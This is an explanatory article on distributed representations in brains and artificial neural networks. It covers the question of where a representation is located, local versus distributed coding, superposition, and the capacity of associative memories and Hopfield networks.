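# Distributed representations and the question of where a representation is

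## What a representation is and what it means to ask where one is

A distributed representation is a pattern over many parts of a system, such as nerve cells, in which each part also helps to carry other representations. The term is used in neuroscience, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Distributed representations complicate the question of where in a system a representation is. Physicians have asked this question about the brain since the nineteenth century, mostly about speech and memory. Researchers now ask it about artificial neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind modern AI, in which they can record every part and alter any of them.

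### Representation, vehicle and content

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of a person who sees an approaching cab and can step out of its way or hail it. The cab is in the street, but whatever steers the person's legs is inside the body, so cognitive scientists commonly suppose that some inner state stands in for the cab and guides the movement. The rings in a tree stump track the tree's age, and a passer-by can count them, but they represent nothing for the tree because no part of it uses them as a record of its age.

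Baker, Lange and colleagues explain in *Use and usability* (2026) that not every field insists on that condition. On the most permissive usage, which is common in machine learning, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. That usage suits some research, but it makes it hard to say where a representation is, because the cab leaves traces in the retina, the optic nerve, the pulse and much else, and every one of them would count. It also doesn't allow a representation to be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. This person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anybody's, yet the person reaches left for an object on the right. We can call that a misrepresentation only if we look at what the rest of the system does with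 the state.

Philosophers separate the *vehicle* of a representation, the physical state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses an adding machine to show the difference. If the machine's two input wheels are set to 3 and 4, gears turn an output wheel to 7. One mapping links the wheel positions to numerals, and another links the numerals to numbers. The number seven has no causal role in this process. Asking where a representation is therefore means asking where its vehicle is. In this example, the vehicle of the number seven is the output wheel, which is in the machine. The content of a representation may be somewhere else, like a cab in the street, or arguably nowhere, like the number seven.

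AI researchers often blur the line between a representation's content and its vehicle, the part of the model that carries that content. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), researchers use the word "feature" both for a component inside a model and for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. What a model represents and which of its parts are the vehicles are separate questions, and a researcher can make progress on one while knowing little about the other.

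### Passing states and standing knowledge

An artificial neural network consists of *units*, very simplified counterparts of nerve cells. Each unit has an *activation*, its momentary value, and each connection between two units has a *weight*, a number that gives its strength. In the standard scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry sets out, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

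activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

If two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The function f might map this sum to a value between 0 and 1, or set it to zero if it falls below a threshold. Units at the same stage of processing form a *layer*. Input units receive the data, output units give the result, and one or more hidden layers lie between them.

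Activations and weights hold information on different timescales. In 1987 Sejnowski and Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. After training, its activations still changed with each new stretch of text, but its weights stayed the same, and they held whatever the network had learned about English spelling. Brains are roughly similar, in that the firing of nerve cells comes and goes in fractions of a second, while the strengths of the synapses connecting them can last for years. Someone who is not thinking about Paris still knows that it is the capital of France. Where a passing thought is and where standing knowledge is are therefore different questions, and they may well have different answers. The distinction is clearer in an artificial network, where training usually stops before use begins, than in a brain, which keeps learning as it acts.

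### Why the location matters

Some reasons for asking are medical. A surgeon about to remove a tumour needs to know which surrounding tissue the patient's speech depends on.

Others concern explanation. A fielder running to catch a ball might work out where it will land and go there. Alternatively, as Martínez describes, the fielder might run so that the ball keeps appearing to move at a constant velocity. The first strategy should involve a brain state that stands for the landing point, so it makes sense to look for one. The second doesn't require such a state, so there may be nothing to find.

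Researchers look for representations in AI models so that they can inspect and correct the models. Williams and colleagues discuss the hope of detecting deception from a model's internal states when its behaviour doesn't reveal it. In 2023 two research groups showed that they could tell from a language model's activations whether a statement given to it was true, and one of them, Azaria and Mitchell, described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state that carries information is a belief only if the system uses it to guide behaviour in a way that fits its content. Both sides could agree about what the researchers had decoded, because the objection was about whether the model used it.

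### Four readings of the question

"Where is this representation?" can mean at least four things. One is which parts *carry* the representation, that is, make up its vehicle. An engineer can usually answer this for a machine by consulting the design, but nobody has such a design for a brain or a trained network.

A different reading asks from which parts the content is *decodable* by an observer. Researchers record activity and fit a statistical model that predicts the content from it (for artificial networks they call the model a probe). Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give a measure of this, which they call sensitivity:

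sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Here s is the feature in question and r is the neural response. H(s) is the initial uncertainty about the feature, in bits, and I(s; r) is how much of that uncertainty knowing r removes. The result runs from 0, when the response reveals nothing about the feature, to 1, when it removes all the uncertainty. Information can stay the same or fall along a causal chain but never rise, so by this measure alone no later brain area could be a better candidate than the eye for where a face is represented. Researchers therefore often also require that a simple decoder, typically one that takes a weighted sum of the activity, can read the content. Such a decoder can read the identity of objects from activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, but not from the retina's output.

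One can also ask which parts the system *needs*, meaning the parts whose loss impairs performance. Researchers test this by removing or silencing a part and seeing what changes, which is called lesioning in brains and ablation in networks. Pohl and colleagues cite work in which chemical lesions of area MT, a region of the visual cortex, specifically impaired monkeys' perception of motion.

Finally, we can ask which parts the system itself uses, meaning which parts it draws the content from. Ideally, a researcher would test this by changing what a part stands for and seeing whether behaviour changes to match. Salzman, Britten and Newsome did roughly this in 1990, also in area MT. They stimulated cells that prefer a particular direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. Such a shift is better evidence of use than a loss of performance after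 a lesion, because a lesion can do harm for many reasons unrelated to the content.

Published schemes make similar distinctions. Baker and colleagues distinguish states that carry information, states whose information is useful for the system's goals, states in a usable format and states that the system actually uses. Pohl and colleagues call actual use "functionality" and argue that it must be assessed causally. Neither scheme has a separate category for states that the system needs. Such a category seems warranted, because a system can use a part that it could do without, and because studying the effects of damage is among the oldest ways of locating anything in the brain.

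### Three disks

Computer storage provides a case in which all four readings have exact answers. *A Case for Redundant Arrays of Inexpensive Disks (RAID)* (Patterson, Gibson and Katz, 1988) proposed replacing large, expensive disks with arrays of small, inexpensive ones. But if each disk lasts 30,000 hours on average, an array of 100 will have a disk failure about every 300 hours, or less than two weeks. To protect against these failures, the paper proposed adding disks that hold redundant information. The simplest arrangement keeps a full copy of every disk. A cheaper one gives each group of disks a single extra disk, which holds the *parity* of the group's data. For two bits, the parity is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

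Suppose a file consists of the two bits 1 and 0. The first disk holds 1, the second holds 0, and the third holds their parity, 1. If the first disk fails, the array can rebuild its contents from the other two. A parity of 1 means that the two bits differ, and the second disk holds 0, so the missing bit must be 1. The table shows how many bits of information an observer gains from reading each combination of disks, assuming that all four possible files were equally likely beforehand.

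| Disks read | About the whole file | About the first bit | About the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The file is stored across all three disks, so all three carry it. An observer can decode it from any two of them but not from one alone. No single disk is needed, though losing any two destroys part of the file. An ordinary read can use the two data disks and ignore the third, which holds the parity, because, as Patterson and colleagues put it, "check data is useful only on a failure". However, the array must also update the parity whenever the data changes.

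Even the first bit is not simple to locate. An investigator who examined the disks one at a time would place it on the first disk, because neither of the others alone reveals anything about it. But the other two together determine the bit, so it survives if the first disk is destroyed.

When the first disk fails, the array starts reading the file from the second and third disks and needs both of them, although nothing on the third disk has changed. Whether the system uses or needs a part can evidently depend on the condition of the other parts as well as on the part itself. This counts against the view that the third disk only protects the file against loss and is not part of its vehicle.

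The same gaps appear in systems that nobody laid out by hand. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a language model represents the expertise of its conversation partner. A probe read this information best at layer 8, but the information began to affect the model's output only near layer 36. The two criteria therefore place the representation about 28 layers apart, although the result comes from a single model and a small set of synthetic conversations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a mismatch in both directions in a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but altering those parts no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, altering them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

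In living brains too, what a behavior needs can differ from what it uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one song region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage there soon recovered. The region would seem necessary to a researcher who only silenced it, but not to one who tested the damaged birds after they had recovered. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the way sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits.

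### Two possible answers

One broad answer to the question of where a representation is says that every representation has a location, which can be found by looking in enough detail. The location could be spread out, such as a set of synapses scattered across the brain, or a particular combination of activations in thousands of units that each have other functions too. On this view, researchers who fail to find a location are using instruments that are too coarse or looking for the wrong kind of part.

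The rival view is that, for some representations, the question of where they are has no good answer. Several candidate vehicles may fit the evidence equally well, with no principled way to choose between them. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, describes this situation for memory traces. The candidates include molecules, synapses and groups of cells, and even the boundaries of one group depend on the measuring technique. Mace presents this as a limit on what neuroscientists know, which leaves open whether there is a fact they are missing. A bolder version holds that there is no such fact, because no separate part or pattern in the system, however finely described, corresponds to that one content and not to others. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that there may be no single correct way to divide an AI model's network into parts, only divisions that serve different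 purposes, such as controlling its output or detecting deception.

The disk example is compatible with either view. The four answers about the disks differ, but each is definite, and anyone who knows how the array works can give all of them. The dispute is over whether brains and trained networks resemble the array in that respect.

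## What makes a representation distributed

The usual definition of a distributed representation goes back to a book chapter from 1986. Philosophers and modellers have since proposed several others. The definitions classify some ordinary cases differently and have different consequences for where a representation can be.

### One unit each, or many to many

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart wrote that the simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. They called this a *local* representation. In a *distributed* representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Their chapter was part of parallel distributed processing (PDP), a research programme that modelled thinking with networks of simple units.

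Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, give ASCII, the code that computers use for text, as a familiar example of a distributed code. ASCII writes A as 1000001, B as 1000010 and C as 1000011. No bit is on only for A, since the first bit is on for all three letters and the last is also on for C.

Spratling and Johnson show that counting active units does not reveal whether a code is distributed. Suppose a network has one unit for each letter of the alphabet. A single letter activates one unit and a pair of letters activates two, so by this count the network would change from a local code to a distributed one, although it works exactly as before. Selectivity is no better as a test. An ASCII bit responds to many characters, but a unit dedicated to somebody's grandmother would also respond to many different views of her.

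In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, Page (2017) defends local models and offers a definition that avoids both problems. For every familiar item of some type, such as a familiar face, at least one unit must reach its maximum activation for that item. The unit may have several copies and may respond more weakly to similar items.

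Hinton and colleagues saw no conflict between distributed representations and the evidence that different brain areas do different jobs. Mental images and sentence structures, for instance, would occupy different modules, while two mental images would be alternative patterns in the same module. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". On their definition, we can locate an active representation in the whole pattern within its module.

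It is harder to say which parts a system with distributed representations needs. Hinton and colleagues described a small network that had learned to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words with 99.9% accuracy, using a middle layer of 20 units that each took part in many words. Removing any one of these units typically made the network slightly worse at several words, without losing any single word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

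When a stored item is not active, its pattern does not exist anywhere in the network, and only the connection strengths that can re-create it remain. Each connection helps to store many items, so Hinton and colleagues concluded that nobody could point to where a particular memory is stored.

### Local for letters, distributed for words

A representation is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities, as Plaut and McClelland pointed out in 2010 in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. Their example was a 1981 model of how people read four-letter words. The model has units that detect pen strokes at each of the four positions, then a unit for each letter at each position, and then a unit for each word. When it reads *time*, four letter units become active, for an initial T, a second I, a third M and a final E. The unit for an initial T also becomes active for *tide* and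 *tool*. The letter units are therefore a local representation of letters and a distributed representation of words.

In this model, one unit represents an initial T, but both the four letter units and a single word unit represent the word *time*. An observer can decode the word from either. Only the connections between the word unit and its letter units encode the fact that *time* is a word. If a researcher removes the word unit, the model no longer recognises *time* as a word, even though the letter units still spell it.

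In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton compares calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving", because motion is always relative to something. Similarly, every unit must represent something, and the representation is local relative to that thing.

One choice of entities can be hard to justify over another. Plaut and McClelland consider a particular piece of toast that someone ate one morning. The eater had never encountered that piece before and so can't have had a unit for it. A local scheme would therefore need a unit for a class of things, such as toast in general. But there are many kinds of bread and many ways of toasting it. Wherever the scheme stops subdividing, a single unit will represent things that differ in ways that matter in some context. Plaut and McClelland therefore see little prospect of a coherent local theory. That conclusion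 seems too strong when applied to Page's definition, which requires units only for familiar items of a type that the theory is about. Whether brains contain such units is a separate, empirical dispute.

Even in a local code, units other than the dedicated one can carry information about an item. In an example from Page, a cell that represents someone's great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to a picture of their grandmother if the two women looked alike, but not to a picture of a giant wrestler. An observer who recorded only from the great-aunt cell could therefore tell which of the two pictures the person was looking at, even though a different cell represents the grandmother.

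### Spreading, coarse coding and sparseness

The philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed uses of the term "distributed" in a 1991 paper, "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?", and found that modellers meant different things by it. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* goes through his candidate definitions. The weakest requires only that a representation be *extended*, meaning that it takes up many units instead of one. Mental images would meet that standard. Some psychologists hold that a visual image occupies an area of cortex laid out like the scene. Such an image covers many cells, but each patch of cortex stands for its own patch of the scene. An extended representation can still have a location under any of the four readings of the where-question. The top left corner of the image would have its own place, and damage there would remove that corner and leave the rest.

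A stronger candidate is *coarse coding*. Suppose a network has to represent the position of a dot on a surface. It could divide the surface into small zones with one unit each, which would be a local code. Alternatively, it could use large, overlapping zones, so that the dot activates many units at once and must lie where all their zones overlap. Hinton and colleagues worked out how the accuracy of such a code depends on the number of units n, the radius r of the zones and the number of dimensions k:

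accuracy ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹

Accuracy here means the number of times the code changes as the dot moves a standard distance. The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, and the dot crosses more boundaries when the zones are larger. For a feature with six dimensions, such as an edge that has an end and a particular orientation in three-dimensional space, doubling the zones' radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32.

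This only works when the features are well spaced. If several dots fall within the width of one zone, the code cannot distinguish many of their possible arrangements. Nearby dots also activate mostly the same units, so they tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network, whether or not the task requires it.

In a coarse code, each active unit indicates a rough position, and only the group of active units together gives the exact one. Losing a unit makes many positions slightly less precise. According to LibreTexts, coarse coding is probably not unique to neural networks, since Venn diagrams also identify something specific by overlapping broad regions.

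Other terms describe how many units an item activates. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers distinguished three kinds of distributed code in 2009:

| Code | Units active for each item | Items to which one unit responds |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Many | Unrelated |
| Coarse | Many | Similar |
| Sparse | Few | Unrelated |

Plaut and McClelland object that this classification mixes two variables that can vary independently. *Sparsity* is the fraction of units that an item activates, and *perplexity* is the degree to which a unit responds to unrelated items. Both are matters of degree. In their view, the task largely determines their values in a trained network. If similar inputs need similar outputs, activity tends to be denser, which helps the network to generalise. Tasks such as recognising faces, where similar inputs may need quite different responses, lead to sparser activity, which reduces interference.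 A sparser code represents each item with fewer units, but those units can also help represent other items.

### Superposition and its rivals

Van Gelder himself proposed that the essence of distribution is *superposition*. Two contents are superposed if the same resources represent both. His doctoral dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), gives a stricter version, in which a single state represents many contents at once.

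A television screen fits the many-to-many definition of 1986, because it displays every picture with the same pixels and each pixel takes part in many pictures. It isn't distributed by the stricter standard, because each state of the screen stands for only one picture. A network's weights are a better example, because one setting of the weights stores all of the network's associations together.

If two contents are fully superposed in this strict sense, the same parts carry both, and removing a part will tend to harm both. We may still be able to distinguish the contents by how they are decoded or used, since an observer with the right decoder, or a later stage of the system with the right connections, might extract one without the other.

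Van Gelder recognised that superposition comes in degrees, and the degree depends on what counts as a resource. If each disk in the three-disk array is a separate resource, only the parity disk superposes anything, because its bit depends on both bits of the file, while each data disk holds just one of them. But if the whole array is one resource, both bits are superposed because they share it, and by the same reasoning every file on an ordinary hard disk would be superposed with every other.

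LibreTexts raises another difficulty, which is that older theories of the mind often used shared resources too. These theories treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols and often represented a concept as a set of features, so the concepts of a robin and a canary might both include "has wings". The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), agreed that breaking concepts into small features was not new, but held that superposition does set distributed networks apart. The objection is stronger against the looser definition than against the strict one, because "has wings" is a separate entry in a feature list with its own meaning, whereas a weight that serves two associations need not correspond to anything they have in common.

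*Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder's later encyclopedia entry, adds the property of *equipotentiality*, which a representation has when any part of it carries the whole content. A hologram comes close, because half of the plate still reproduces the entire scene, though less sharply. Equipotentiality requires more of each part than superposition does, but it can occur without superposition. For example, an array can keep a full copy of a file on each of two disks without superposing anything. The content can be decoded from either disk, so neither one in particular is needed, but one can still ask which copy the system used on a given occasion.

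According to the same entry, this approach may be misguided, because all of these definitions concern how contents correspond to parts, and the essence of distribution might be something else. The philosopher John Haugeland looked instead at the contents themselves. He argued, as Martin Roth explains in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, that pictures and sentences differ in the structure of what they represent. The sentence "the Earth is round" identifies an object and one of its properties, while a silhouette of the Earth represents only a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. A photograph of the written sentence records the sentence but doesn't share its content.

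Haugeland asked whether distributed representation is another kind of representation defined by its content. If it is, calling a representation distributed describes its content and doesn't answer any of the four readings of the question of where it is. A pattern spread over a million cells might then not count as distributed.

### Sixteen coloured shapes

Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the term covers two competing strategies. His example comes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 described four ways binary units could represent coloured shapes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses a version with four colours and four shapes, sixteen items in all. The table gives an illustrative code of each type for four of these items, with spaces separating groups of units.

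| Item | Local (16 units) | Semi-local (8 units) | Semi-distributed (6 units) | Highly distributed (4 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1000 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 1000 | 101 110 | 1010 |
| Red circle | 0100 0000 0000 0000 | 1000 0100 | 101 101 | 0101 |
| Green square | 0000 1000 0000 0000 | 0100 1000 | 110 110 | 0110 |
| Green circle | 0000 0100 0000 0000 | 0100 0100 | 110 101 | 1001 |

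The local code has a unit for each combination of colour and shape. The semi-local code has a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape. The semi-distributed code represents each of the four colours as a pattern across three units (blue is 011 and yellow is 111) and each shape as a pattern across three more. The highly distributed code arbitrarily assigns the sixteen possible patterns of four units to the sixteen combinations.

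Thorpe also proposed a test. A code is local if we can interpret a unit by itself, and distributed if we also need to know what other units are doing. The first unit of the semi-distributed code, for example, is on for red, green and yellow. Spratling and Johnson object that we could invent a word for "red, green or yellow", which would give the unit a clear meaning. That is fair, but the new word wouldn't help anyone tell from this unit alone whether the object was red or green. Thorpe's test is about decoding, and doesn't show which units the system needs or uses.

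Olah sees two separate strategies in the four codes rather than a single progression from local to distributed. The semi-local code uses *composition*, representing an object by combining independent features. The highly distributed code uses *superposition* in the narrower sense now common in AI research, in which a network represents more features than it has units or dimensions. This code has sixteen features, one per combination, but only four units. The semi-distributed code mixes the two. A code can therefore be distributed without superposition in this sense. The semi-local code spreads each object over two units and reuses those units for other objects, but it has no more features than units, with eight of each.

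Composition helps a network to generalise. A later unit that has learned to respond to the unit for green will respond to a green star even if no green star appeared in training. In the highly distributed code, the pattern for a green star has no systematic relation to the patterns for other green things, so what the network learns about them doesn't carry over to the star. Hinton and colleagues had described a similar benefit of overlapping patterns. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are alike, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically predict that gorillas do too.

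The codes also differ in what a *linear read-out* can extract. A linear read-out is a later unit that takes a weighted sum of the activations and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold. In the semi-local code, it can detect green from the green unit alone. In the semi-distributed code, it can add the first two colour units and subtract the third, which gives 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for red and blue. In the highly distributed code, no set of weights can detect green. Each of the four units is on for exactly one of the two green items in the table and exactly one of the two red ones, so for any weights the two green sums have the same total as the two red sums. That would be impossible if both green sums were above the threshold and both red sums below it.

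The local code allows the most flexible read-out. For example, a later unit can respond to green squares and red circles but not to green circles or red squares. The semi-local code cannot support this, because no weighted sum of its units separates the two groups. Hinton and colleagues illustrated the same problem with a tiny vocabulary in which *wig* and *leg* are words but *weg* and *lig* are not. No weighted sum of the individual letters separates the words from the non-words. Adding units for the pairs *wi* and *le* solves the problem without giving each word its own unit.

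A read-out can also detect red in the local code by adding up the four units for red things. But Olah doubts that this code has a feature for red, since its units stand only for combinations. So red can be decoded from the local code even though it arguably has no vehicle of its own.

Sharing units causes another problem when several things are present. The semi-local code gives the same pattern for a green square with a red circle as for a green circle with a red square, which Hinton and colleagues call the *binding problem*. In the semi-distributed code, red and green together switch on all three colour units, which is the pattern for yellow.

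Olah explains the competition between the strategies by counting patterns. Together, m on-off units can form 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so m units can represent at most m such features. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same units can represent 2ᵐ different items. Between these extremes, features that seldom occur together leave many patterns unused, and a network can use those patterns to represent more features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) analyses this with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering mostly-zero signals from a few measurements.

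In the semi-local code, one unit represents green, and the system can read the colour from that unit. The semi-distributed code has no unit for green, but represents it with the first two colour units together. Olah suggests treating such combinations as the features. In the highly distributed code, a green square still has its own pattern, but no unit or weighted sum of units corresponds to green.

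A feature can also be spread over several units when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose one unit holds a + b and another holds a − b. Both depend on both quantities, but adding the two activations gives 2a, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2b. Each quantity therefore has its own axis if the code is described with different axes. AI researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating every such unit as a sign of superposition. The two units here would look polysemantic to anyone who recorded from them one at a time, even though the network has as many units as features.

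## How one set of weights can store many items

Hinton and colleagues concluded that nobody could point to where a network stores a particular memory, because every connection helps to store many memories. A reader can check this by hand in a network with two memories and eight weights.

### Two memories in eight weights

The network has four input units and two output units, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. It should produce y₁ = (1, 1) when it receives x₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½), and y₂ = (1, −1) when it receives x₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½).

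To store a pair, we multiply each output value by each input value and put the product on the connection between those two units. The resulting grid of numbers is the *outer product* of the output and the input. To store both pairs, we add their grids. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1972.

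| Weights | From input 1 | From input 2 | From input 3 | From input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, to output 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| First pair, to output 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Second pair, to output 1 | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| Second pair, to output 2 | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| **Sum, to output 1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum, to output 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Given x₁, both outputs are ½ + ½ = 1. Given x₂, the first output is ½ + ½ = 1 and the second is −½ − ½ = −1, so both recalls are exact.

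If the first weight, from input 1 to output 1, drops to zero, the recalls become (½, 1) and (½, −1), so the loss degrades both memories equally.

The next weight in that row is already zero, because the two memories contributed +½ and −½ to it. Cutting that connection changes nothing, although both memories helped to set its value. Four of the eight weights are zero for this reason, and a researcher who tried to locate the memories by cutting one connection at a time would miss all four.

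There seems to be good reason to count a weight of zero among the parts that carry both memories, even though it amounts to no connection. To erase the first memory and keep the second, we have to subtract the first pair's grid, which lowers every weight by ½, including the zeros. The zero weights must therefore change, even though the network doesn't need them to recall either pair.

The erasure also shows that the memories are separable. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular, meaning that their *dot product*, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. We can therefore describe the input with x₁ and x₂ as two of its axes, and add two more axes perpendicular to both. In this description the weights are:

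| | Along x₁ | Along x₂ | Third axis | Fourth axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To output 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each memory now has a column of its own, and erasing a memory means setting its column to zero. Hinton and colleagues were right that no connection belongs to one memory, but each memory does have a place, which is a direction in the space of inputs. (Some philosophers have argued from less tidy networks that beliefs stored in this way have no separate existence.)

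### When inputs overlap

This neat separation depends on the inputs being perpendicular. If all inputs have length 1 and we store the pairs by adding outer products, the network responds to input xₖ with

yₖ + the sum over all other pairs j of (xⱼ · xₖ) yⱼ

The recall also includes every other stored output, in proportion to the overlap between its input and the current one. This is called *interference*. For example, if x₂ is replaced with (½, ½, ½, −½), its dot product with x₁ is ½, and the recalls become (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), each a blend of the two stored outputs.

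A system that stores facts by superposition can retrieve them exactly even when their inputs are similar, provided no input is a weighted sum of the others. For example, the weights (⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 0) for the first output and (0, 0, 0, 2) for the second recall both overlapping pairs exactly. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing blended retrieval for similar inputs as inherent in any such system. However, inputs that lie closer together need larger weights to separate them, and larger weights magnify small errors in the input.

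The correction complicates the question of where the first memory is, because the memory's share of the weights now depends on what else the network stores. When its neighbour was perpendicular, erasing the first memory meant subtracting ½ from every weight. With the overlapping neighbour, it means subtracting ⅓ from the first three weights in each row and 1 from the last, even though the memory still links the same input to the same output.

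Hinton and colleagues point out that the effect of overlap between patterns counts as interference when the items are unrelated and as generalisation when they are alike. In their example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions generalises this to gorillas, because part of the pattern is common to all apes. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the earlier change on the connections from that common part. The fact about chimpanzees is then stored only on the connections from the units that distinguish them from other apes, so its location has changed even though the network was taught nothing new about chimpanzees.

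### The capacity of a Hopfield network

If a network only takes weighted sums, an input that is 60% of one stored cue and 40% of another produces a 60/40 mixture of the two memories. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that usually settles on the memory with the larger share instead. Each unit is either on or off and connects to every other unit. The weights are again sums of outer products, but here each pattern is paired with itself. To recall a pattern, we set the units to a partial or corrupted version of it and let them update one at a time. Each unit turns on if its weighted input is above a threshold and off if it is below.

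When each connection is equally strong in both directions, these updates can never raise a quantity that Hopfield defined by analogy with physical energy:

E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the state of unit i, Tᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs of different units. The network therefore has to come to rest, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Storing a pattern adds a valley, so that the network can come to rest in that pattern.

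*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many patterns a network can store by comparing signal with noise. The network has N units, each with a value of +1 or −1, and stores K random patterns. When the network is in one of these patterns, that pattern pushes each unit towards the correct value with a strength of about N. The other patterns push at random, with a combined strength of typically √(KN). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore √(N/K). If this ratio must be at least 2.6, so that a given unit goes wrong about once in 200 times, the network can store at most about 0.15N patterns.

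Hopfield's simulations gave results close to this. With 5 patterns in 100 units, recall was almost always exact. With 15, about half of the patterns settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in quite different states. A later calculation put the limit for very large networks at about 0.138 patterns per unit, according to *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026). The limit is lower if every pattern must be recalled perfectly. *Robust Exponential Memory in Hopfield Networks* gives this limit as n/(4 ln n) for n units, which is about 5 patterns for 100 units.

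Past the limit, the network loses all its patterns, not just the surplus ones, because each wrong unit sends wrong signals to the others. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) calls this the "blackout catastrophe". Hopfield found that he could prevent it simply by stopping the weights from growing beyond a fixed size, such as 3 in either direction. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, so the network keeps only recent memories.

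Patterns that are too similar can interfere with each other even when the number stored is well below the limit. Hopfield stored seven random patterns in 100 units, along with an eighth that resembled one of the seven. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, their stable states were usually distinct but had shifted from the stored patterns. When they differed in 10, they often fused into one stable state.

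Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found a similar fusion on a larger scale in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In a two-dimensional toy version, the training data were points on a circle. A model trained on two points had a separate valley for each. With nine points, valleys appeared where there was no data. With 1,000, the valleys had merged into a level ring, and no part of the landscape corresponded to one training point and not to its neighbours. Such a model has learned the circle, so it makes little sense to ask where it stores a particular point.

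For random patterns and ordinary pairwise weights, no learning rule can store more than 2n patterns in n units, according to *Robust Exponential Memory in Hopfield Networks*. Krotov and colleagues describe *dense associative memories*, which raise this limit by using a steeper energy function. If each pattern's overlap with the current state enters the energy as a cube instead of a square, capacity grows with n² instead of n, and an exponential function allows about 2^(n/2) patterns. But the cubic version needs a weight for every group of three units, or about n³ weights instead of n². The exponential version doesn't reduce to a fixed set of weights between units, and its formula uses a full list of the stored patterns. Each memory has its own entry in that list, so some of the extra capacity comes from giving up superposition.

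### Damage and relearning

A Hopfield network fails catastrophically when it stores too many patterns, but it usually tolerates damage. Hopfield reported that errors increase slowly as connections fail, a property now known as *graceful degradation*. Even replacing every weight with its sign, +1 or −1, did limited harm. A network of 100 units storing 9 patterns with these simplified weights made about as many errors as it did storing 12 with the full weights.

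Graceful degradation has limits too. When Hopfield kept only one direction of each two-way connection, the ratio of signal to noise fell by a factor of √2. Since that ratio is √(N/K), the network could hold only half as many patterns at the same error rate. A network with plenty of spare capacity might lose half its connections with little effect, but a nearly full one would probably fail.

Hinton and colleagues also damaged and retrained their network that gives the meanings of 20 words. Adding noise to every connection of its middle layer reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. During retraining, it improved much faster than it had at the same accuracy the first time. More surprisingly, its performance also improved substantially on a few words they had left out of the retraining, even though the pairings of words and meanings were random. They called this a "qualitative signature" of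 distributed representations.

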